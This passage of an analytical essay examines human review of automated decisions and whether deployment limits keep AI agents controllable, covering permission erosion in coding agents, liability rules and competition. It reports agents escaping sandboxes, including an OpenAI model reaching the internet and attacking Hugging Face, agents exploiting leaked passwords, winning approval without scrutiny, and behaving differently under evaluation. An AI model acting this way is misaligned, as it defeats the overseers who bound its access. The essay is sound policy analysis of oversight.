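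He concludes that these policies can legitimise faulty systems. Suppose an agency would reject software that wrongly accused 10% of the people it assessed. If the agency believes a reviewer will catch nine in ten of these errors, it expects only 1% of people to be wrongly accused and adopts the software. If the reviewer catches only 13.6%, as the testers did in Anthropic's experiment, the actual figure is 8.6%. The agency has then adopted a system it would have rejected, and it can blame the reviewer for the errors.

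Evidence from Michigan's unemployment agency gives some support to Green's doubts about reviewers. The state reversed nearly half of the fraud findings it re-examined in a group of cases that employees had apparently worked on. But the claim about legitimacy depends on what would have happened if no reviewer had been required. If the agency would have used the software anyway, even a weak reviewer prevents some harm. A private employer usually needs nobody's permission to buy dismissal software, so a required reviewer probably affects its decision less, although having one may reassure customers or a judge.

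### A dismissal recommended by software

National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* gives the example of software that reads timecards and flags an employee for chronic absenteeism when the employee was on legally protected leave. Suppose such software recommends 200 dismissals a year at a large employer, and 20 are wrong, mostly for this reason. Each wrongful dismissal costs the employee $15,000 in lost pay. It costs the employer $1,000 on average, because few of these employees take legal action. A reviewer's time costs $60 an hour. All these figures are invented.

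If a rule requires only a signature, a manager spends two minutes on a summary and signs. A reasoned review takes 90 minutes, because someone has to read the personnel file, hear from the employee and write down reasons. The table also includes a 15-minute check of the software's output against the timecards.

| | Signature | Check against timecards | Reasoned review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of reviews per year | $400 | $3,000 | $18,000 |
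| Wrongful dismissals caught | 1 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Wrongful dismissals that go ahead | 19 | 16 | 4 |
| Employees' losses | $285,000 | $240,000 | $60,000 |
| Employer's total cost, including its own losses | $19,400 | $19,000 | $22,000 |

Without a law, the employer does best by checking the timecards. The reasoned review would cost it only $3,000 more and save employees $180,000. But the reviewer might also reject some justified dismissals, which would cost the employer more.

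A signature alone would break California's rule, because the manager would have corroborated nothing. Checking the timecards might satisfy it, since the Act lets a reviewer use the same data as the software. But the timecards would show only that the employee was absent, not whether the leave was protected, so the reviewer could repeat the software's mistake. Requiring reviewers to consult at least one independent source would close this gap.

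The penalty is small, but its size matters less than whether it is enforced. If the law clearly required the reasoned review and each dismissal counted as a violation, breaking the rule 200 times would risk $100,000 in penalties to save $3,000. A 3% chance of having to pay would cancel the savings. If nobody enforces the rule, a much larger penalty would make no difference.

### Making a required review work

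Lawmakers could require employers to test their reviewers. Green proposes that an agency should have to show evidence that its form of oversight works, and let the public scrutinise that evidence, before it adopts an algorithm. In the dismissal example, an employer could plant 20 deliberately wrong recommendations and stop them before they affect any employee. The manager who only signs would catch about one, and the careful reviewer about 16. A difference that large is easy to measure, unlike the rate of a rare disaster. The test would cost $1,800 in review time.

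Reviewers also need enough authority and time. EU rules already require them to have authority, but neither Article 14 nor Article 22 sets a minimum time for each case. At 90 minutes per case, a reviewer can finish about five in an eight-hour day. If an inspector finds that one reviewer decides 30 a day, that reviewer spends an average of at most 16 minutes on each, whatever the written procedure requires.

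A right to contest a dismissal brings in information that the reviewer may lack, since employees know why they were absent. If a quarter of the 19 employees wrongly dismissed under the signature rule appealed and 80% of them succeeded, the appeals would correct about four dismissals. That would help, but requiring a reasoned review instead of a signature would prevent 15 wrongful dismissals. Appeals also come after employees have lost their jobs, and employees can appeal only if they know what happened.

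Liability for the outcome would give the employer more freedom to choose how to prevent errors. If it had to compensate every wrongly dismissed employee in full, it would pay another $285,000 a year with the signature but only another $60,000 with the reasoned review, so it would have good reason to choose the review even if no rule required it. Unlike a signature rule, liability would also give it a reason to look for something better. Connecting the software to its leave records, for example, could prevent most of the errors before anyone reviewed them.

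But liability depends on employees discovering and proving the error, which many would not manage. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a proposed directive that would have made some claims about harm from AI easier to prove. Liability therefore works best alongside duties such as California's notice and burden of proof, which help employees and regulators identify wrongful dismissals.

### Agents that edit code or move money

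Most of an AI agent's actions fall outside these rules because Article 22 covers decisions about individual people. Under the former UK version, even a decision to send someone tailored marketing wasn't restricted unless it affected them significantly, according to the British regulator's guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about automated decision-making and profiling?* (ICO). An agent that deletes a company's database may cause far more damage than one that wrongly refuses a loan, but Article 22 doesn't cover the deletion because it isn't a decision about a person.

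California's law covers only discipline and dismissal, and its definition of an automated decision system excludes tools such as firewalls and software that manages access to accounts. The AI Act's high-risk list doesn't include ordinary coding agents. It covers AI used as a safety component in critical infrastructure, such as electricity supply, so an agent used this way could fall under Article 14.

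An agent can also affect protected decisions indirectly. Suppose a coding agent changes the dismissal software so that it counts fewer absences as legitimate. In California, a person would have to corroborate each resulting dismissal, but none of these rules requires anyone to approve the agent's individual commands. The reviewer might see a sudden rise in dismissal recommendations without knowing that the software had changed.

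If the web shop's refund agent refuses a $15 refund, the refusal is unlikely to affect the customer significantly enough for Article 22 to apply. The article probably would apply if the agent closed a seller's account for suspected fraud and cut off the seller's income.

EU law generally requires banks to verify a payer's identity with two separate factors, such as a password and a phone, before an electronic payment. Banks can skip this for some online payments of up to €30 and for recipients the payer has marked as trusted. These exemptions work much like an agent's allow rules, but the law limits how broad they can be. Banks normally have to refund unauthorised payments, which gives them a reason to add other checks. It's less clear who should pay when a user authorises an agent and it buys the wrong thing.

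Users of coding agents have less protection of either kind. The revised EU product liability directive treats software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It lets individuals claim compensation for destroyed or corrupted data, but not for data used for professional purposes. A company that loses its production database would therefore usually have to rely on its contract with the agent's vendor.

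## Whether erosion defeats the claim that deployment choices bound agents

The argument that deployment choices will keep AI agents governable, however capable their models become, has three premises:

1. What an agent can do in the world depends on the access people give it, as well as on its model's capability.
2. Deployers decide how much access to give.
3. Where the stakes are high, deployers will keep the limits tight enough.

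Delegation creep mainly weakens the claim that deployers will keep tight limits on agents. Even when deployers loosen those limits, an agent's reach still depends on what people grant it, unless the agent breaks out of its limits.

### Why some writers expect the limits to hold

In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish an AI system's capability from its power, meaning its ability to change the world around it. They describe people losing control of AI in two steps. Growing capability first gives a system more power, and the powerful system then acts against human interests. Researchers who worry about superintelligence tend to doubt that anyone can prevent the first step, so they try to give the system acceptable goals. Narayanan and Kapoor think people can prevent that step by controlling what capable systems can access.

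They don't expect people to approve every action because, they write, in most settings that kind of approval either becomes a rubber stamp or loses out to a less safe competitor. So they had already allowed for much of the erosion since seen with coding agents. They rely instead on audits, least privilege, reversible actions, monitoring that calls in a person when a system behaves unexpectedly, and circuit breakers that stop the system at a set threshold.

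Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that deployers would have reasons to use these controls. They expect poorly controlled AI to be "too error prone to make business sense", and they think a system will have to perform well on minor work before anyone trusts it with important decisions. Firms will always be tempted to let AI handle larger tasks from start to finish, they write, but the added risk will act as a "natural check". They present this as the median outcome, not a certainty, and want regulation to reinforce it.

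Lee came to a similar view after testing Claude Code. In Understanding AI's *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard*, he admits that he often didn't understand the commands he was approving, got annoyed with the prompts and gave the agent blanket permission for many common commands. But the agent could reach only the folder he was working in. Other coding agents run in separate virtual machines in the cloud. Lee thinks least privilege is easier to apply to agents than to employees. An employee needs enough access for a week of varied work, whereas a firm can start a new copy of an agent for each task, give it only what that task requires, and delete it if the result is bad.

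For important decisions outside a sandbox, Lee expects organisations to keep an old procedure, in which someone writes a proposal, other people review it, and only then does the organisation carry it out. This costs little when carrying out the plan is slow. If the agent takes time *a* to write the plan, review takes *r* and execution takes *x*, skipping the review makes the whole job faster by a factor of

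1 + *r* / (*a* + *x*)

Lee's example is a factory whose blueprint an agent draws in five minutes. If review takes a month and construction takes 18 months, skipping the review makes the project only about 1.06 times as fast. For the coding agent that worked for six minutes and then waited ten for a reviewer, *x* was close to zero, so skipping the review would have made the task about 2.7 times as fast. Refunds, emails, trades and database changes also take effect within seconds. Lee's argument is therefore a good reason to expect companies to keep reviewing factory plans, but a weak one for expecting the same with refunds.

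He also argues that reviewers know things the agent doesn't. A chief executive who sees a blueprint may realise that she forgot to mention an important goal. Such review improves the result even when the agent has made no mistake, so a firm has its own reason to keep it. This argument roughly fits the behaviour of Claude Code users, who reject plans far more often than permission prompts. People may keep reviewing an agent's goals long after they stop reviewing its methods.

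As evidence about competition, Lee cites banks and health care providers, which could already work faster with less review. They choose not to because the people who sign off on a bad decision can face serious consequences. But their competitors mostly follow the same rules, as airlines do with the rule requiring a second pilot. Firms that use agents for coding or customer service usually share no such rules.

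### The objection from competition

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) argues that AI systems could gain influence without plotting for it, if people hand it to them. As agents become faster and cheaper than human workers, companies, governments and militaries might have to cut back on expensive human verification or be outcompeted. A deployer could still choose to keep its limits on agents, but it might go out of business as a result.

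The objection is not absolute, because Bengio and his co-authors say only that erosion might happen, and they propose ways to prevent it. Developers would have to show that their plans keep risks acceptable, and would be liable for harm they could have foreseen. Governments would prepare to restrict how much autonomy exceptionally capable systems have in key social roles. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) also recommends setting common safety rules and keeping people involved in key decisions, so that someone double-checks the irreversible ones.

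Narayanan and Kapoor also worry about races to deploy AI and want regulation to end them, so both sides agree that unregulated competition will remove some checks. They disagree about how much protection market forces provide before regulation is in place, and how much damage a single failure could do.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends the objection to the institutions that would write the rules. It argues that economies and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems depend on human work. Labour receives about 60% of US GDP, and consumer spending accounts for about 70%. If AI did most of the work, governments could tax AI profits instead of wages and would have less reason to listen to citizens. Companies could also spend their growing wealth on lobbying against limits.

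Kulveit and his co-authors also think that using one institution to correct another can backfire. If the state supports people who have lost their jobs to AI, they depend on a state that no longer depends on their work. All of this could happen even if every AI system followed its instructions.

Their comparison is with states that live on oil revenue, which tend to depend less on their citizens. But Norway has earned a great deal from oil and remained a democracy, so strong institutions can survive this change in a government's income. Another weakness, according to *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), is that such scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI. In Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan instead expects bottlenecks to spread AI's effects over decades, which would give institutions more time to respond.

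Evidence of delegation creep supports only the beginning of Kulveit and colleagues' argument. A rise in auto-approved coding sessions doesn't show that governments need their citizens less. David Duvenaud, a co-author, told Wiblin in an interview that he has no "slam-dunk story" for why people wouldn't keep some small share of the wealth forever. He expects life to improve for most people at first, with the danger coming later, once growth has made some basic resource scarce. This makes the theory hard to test early, because an optimist would also predict cheaper goods and better services.

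### Whether the risk of failure restrains deployers

Frequent errors restrain deployers, because a shop soon notices an agent that refunds the wrong customer every day. According to the Berkman Klein Center (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan co-wrote a paper proposing that developers measure agents' reliability separately from their accuracy, because reliability has lagged behind. As long as agents are unreliable, buyers have a practical reason to limit them.

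This reason weakens as agents improve. Suppose an agent gets one job in 100 wrong and each mistake costs $100, so expected harm is $1 per job. A better model gets one job in 1,000 wrong, so the firm lets it work on systems where a mistake costs $5,000. Expected harm rises to $5 per job, but the firm sees a tenth as many mistakes, so it may well conclude that the agent has become safer.

If disasters are rare, careless firms can also do well for years. Suppose a firm saves $200,000 a year by dropping its checks but takes on a 2% annual chance of losing $20 million. The expected loss is $400,000 a year, so dropping the checks loses money on average. Yet about 90 out of 100 such firms would get through five years without a disaster, and each would be $1 million ahead of a careful rival. Managers looking for a successful firm to copy would mostly find careless ones. A firm with only $5 million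 to lose would profit from dropping its checks even on average, because its expected loss would be $100,000 a year.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect unchecked work to build up. In its model, the work agents do grows in proportion to computing power, while a firm's capacity to check it grows more slowly because attention and experience are scarce. As an invented example, if a firm goes from 1,000 agent decisions a month to 10,000 and the share it checks falls from 80% to 30%, its unchecked decisions rise from 200 to 7,000. The paper still predicts that companies that invest in checking will win in the long run by earning a reputation for reliability. This requires customers to be able to distinguish reliable firms from those that have just been lucky.

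Deployers also don't always make a system prove itself on minor work before trusting it with more. Freddie Mac's early results came from a much stricter system than the one lenders relied on five years later. Auto mode became the default for high-stakes coding sessions at the same time as for routine ones. Bengio and colleagues add that advanced systems might behave differently during evaluation, in which case a good record on minor tasks would be weak evidence of how they would handle major ones. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this kind of deception an engineering problem that developers already test for and that better AI will help them detect.

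OpenAI is the hardest case for relying on self-interest. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, a September 2026 essay in AI as Normal Technology, Kapoor and Narayanan conclude that known control methods would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face and that OpenAI's protections were inadequate. OpenAI had expertise, money and a reputation to protect. If those weren't enough to make it use the available controls, a smaller firm with less to lose is unlikely to do better on its own.

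Kapoor and Narayanan now call on policymakers to make clear that AI companies are liable for what their agents do. They also want standards for how companies are organised, so that staff use the controls that researchers develop. They supported regulation in their original essay too, but predicted that market forces would be the main reason people stayed in control.

### Limits that an agent can break

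OpenAI tried to keep its models off the internet, but they reached it anyway. An agent has the access people meant to give it, plus whatever it can gain by exploiting weaknesses such as a software flaw or a password left in a file. A capable agent can therefore gain power without anyone granting it more access.

A reader of Lee's article commented that a sandbox works only if the agent can't hack its way out, and human approval works only if the agent can't persuade people to approve its plans. The agent might not need to lie, because people could stop questioning an agent whose plans were reliably good. Lee answers part of this by pointing out that organisations have long experience of supervising people who scheme. But he also says he doesn't really believe in superintelligence, and the reader thinks his argument depends on that disbelief.

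Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't be meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. They may be right, but an agent may not need to be unusually persuasive to get past an approval step. The testers in Anthropic's experiment approved 86% of the dangerous commands without anyone trying to persuade them.

Many AI safety researchers took the Hugging Face attack as a failure of alignment that will get worse as agents learn to conceal their reasoning, while security specialists mostly blamed a company that had skipped basic precautions. AI as Normal Technology accepts part of each view, arguing that OpenAI could have prevented this attack but that controlling more capable agents is "not a solved problem" and will take further research. The attack is therefore good evidence that a poorly built limit doesn't bind a capable agent, but weak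 evidence about whether a well-built one would.

More capable AI can also strengthen the limits. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that defenders have an advantage because they can search their own systems for flaws before an attacker does. OpenAI ran such a search before it resumed training in October. But searching works only if defenders do it before they deploy the agent and fix the flaws they find.

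A limit can also become outdated while an agent is working. In *When the sandbox won't hold*, Ramesh (2026) reports that Daniel Alabi, an engineering professor at the University of Illinois, thinks OpenAI relied too much on its judgement of the model's intent at the start of the test. He says a long task can create new risks as the agent gains new capabilities, and he wants a new decision after each such change about which tools the agent may use and whether it should continue.

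The refund agent could have the same problem if a customer pasted an administrator's password into a complaint. The agent could then reach more than the owner had allowed, although nobody had changed a setting. Access that expires after each task would limit the damage, but the list of permissions the owner wrote months earlier would no longer describe what the agent could do.

### How many careless deployers it takes

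The claim that deployers will keep the limits tight could mean that most will or that all will, and which meaning matters depends on the harm.

| Harm | Careless deployers it takes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Local damage | One for each accident | An agent deletes its own company's database |
| Damage through a dominant product | One very large deployer | An agent on nearly every consumer device deletes people's data |
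| Escape | One of any size | An agent copies itself onto other organisations' computers |
| Loss of human influence | Most, over many years | Firms and governments no longer need people's work |

Preventing most ordinary accidents doesn't require every deployer to be careful. If a rule makes nine out of ten equally risky deployers safe, it prevents about 90% of the damage. Kulveit and colleagues' scenario also requires widespread carelessness, though they argue that competition would cause it.

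Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge both cases in which one deployer could be enough. They would address a dominant product by preventing such a concentration of power. They regard catastrophe from an escaped agent as a speculative risk, meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero. Their main defence is to protect the systems it would attack, so that safety doesn't depend on every deployer containing its agents.

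Suppose each of 1,000 deployers has a 0.1% chance a year of letting a dangerous agent escape. The chance of at least one escape is then about 63% a year. If a law cuts the risk to 0.001% for 990 of them and the other ten ignore it, the yearly chance falls to about 2%, but the chance over 30 years is still about 45%. These figures are invented, and an escape might not lead to catastrophe, since an agent that found only well-protected systems might do little harm.

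Deployers also don't decide as independently as the argument assumes, because many keep their vendor's default settings. One vendor's careless default can affect thousands of customers at once. But a regulator that wants safer defaults has only a few vendors to deal with.

### Whether software keeps the choice in human hands

When software replaces a human approver, people may still control the agent by deciding in advance what it should do. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, imagine an agent that handles dozens of messages an hour for a research leader. Approving every reply would take up the time the agent was supposed to save, but if she looked only at overall patterns, she could miss a reply that mishandled confidential work.

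Baum and his co-authors propose that, before the agent starts, the person overseeing it set out rules, values and conditions for referring a message to her. Afterwards, she inspects the logs and the agent's justifications, and revises the rules. They consider this real human oversight, and arguably compatible with Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, provided that people can still step in when her conditions call for it.

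Under a test of control from earlier philosophical work, a system tracks a person's reason if it would have behaved differently had the reason been different. A system can track immediate reasons well but broader ones badly. A self-driving car may brake for every pedestrian and still fail to reflect its owner's wish to arrive safely rather than quickly. Similarly, a refund agent could stay within a $200 limit on each refund and still pay the same fraudster 40 times.

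This kind of control can fail in four ways: someone writes the wrong rules, the rules don't carry over properly into the system, the agent doesn't follow them, or nobody checks what happened. A developer who writes her own rules for auto mode and reads the logs is still largely in control. Someone who starts in auto mode by default has written no rules, so Anthropic decides what the classifier blocks.

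People make the important choices in both cases, but the person choosing may work for the vendor and know nothing about the deployer's systems. Adding software to check the agent doesn't necessarily help. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* warns that a checker with the same model assumptions or data will inherit the agent's failures.

Control over each agent also doesn't guarantee control over their combined effect. If every bank in a country instructed its lending agent to avoid the same kind of borrower, each bank would get what it asked for, but those borrowers couldn't get a loan from any bank. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that people could lose influence even while they are still doing the work. Before people compete with autonomous agents, they will probably compete with teams of people and AI assistants. If such teams win because they are more efficient, but their output reflects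 human values less well, important work could drift away from those values even with a person on every team.

### Three claims to keep apart

Erosion defeats the claim that limits hold by themselves. Claude Code users wrote very broad allow rules, and the software company that doubled its output merged far more code without human review. Some of this loosening may have been harmless, but people often did it without measuring the risk, so we can't assume they stopped at a safe point.

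Erosion does not defeat the claim that institutions can make limits hold. A rule that binds every airline has kept two pilots in the cockpit, and US brokers must run automatic checks on orders before sending them to the market. Erosion where no such rule exists is not evidence that regulation fails, just as unsafe steamboats were not evidence of this before they were regulated. Kulveit and colleagues' argument threatens the claim more seriously, because it concerns whether governments will keep such rules. Governments' recent record is mixed. The EU postponed its oversight duties and Britain loosened its rule on automated decisions, but California added a new protection against dismissal by software.

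Erosion is much less relevant to agents that can defeat their limits, because a firm could keep every limit in place and still lose control of such an agent. The breaches at OpenAI and Anthropic happened during security tests with inadequate or misconfigured controls, and they don't appear to have followed a gradual widening of permissions. Erosion would still make such an agent more dangerous, because each additional password or connection gives it more to exploit, and a reviewer who no longer reads the prompts won't notice the first signs of trouble.

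Different evidence would settle each claim.

| Claim | Would support it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Limits hold by themselves | Customers and insurers abandon careless firms before a regulator acts | Firms drop checks that their own tests show to be useful, and gain customers |
| Institutions can make limits hold | Reviewers still catch most planted errors years after a law required the review | Governments repeal effective rules under pressure from firms, despite strong public opposition |
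| Well-built limits bind capable agents | Independent testers find that new models can't escape a properly built sandbox | A model escapes although staff had applied every known control correctly |

Kulveit and colleagues suggest several measures, including AI's share of GDP, the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, and how much AI systems spend without supervision. If these rose, the economy would be depending less on people, as their theory predicts. But researchers would also have to show that people were losing influence over governments and companies, since the theory could be right about the economy and wrong about politics.

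Narayanan and Kapoor propose watching how quickly firms adopt AI for consequential tasks. Their optimism depends partly on slow adoption, which gives regulators time to act. Rapid adoption in hospitals or banks would therefore weaken their case even before anything went wrong.

Sandbox tests would give the most direct evidence about capable agents, but their results apply only to the models tested. Testers would have to repeat them for each more capable model and whenever a deployer gave the agent a new tool.
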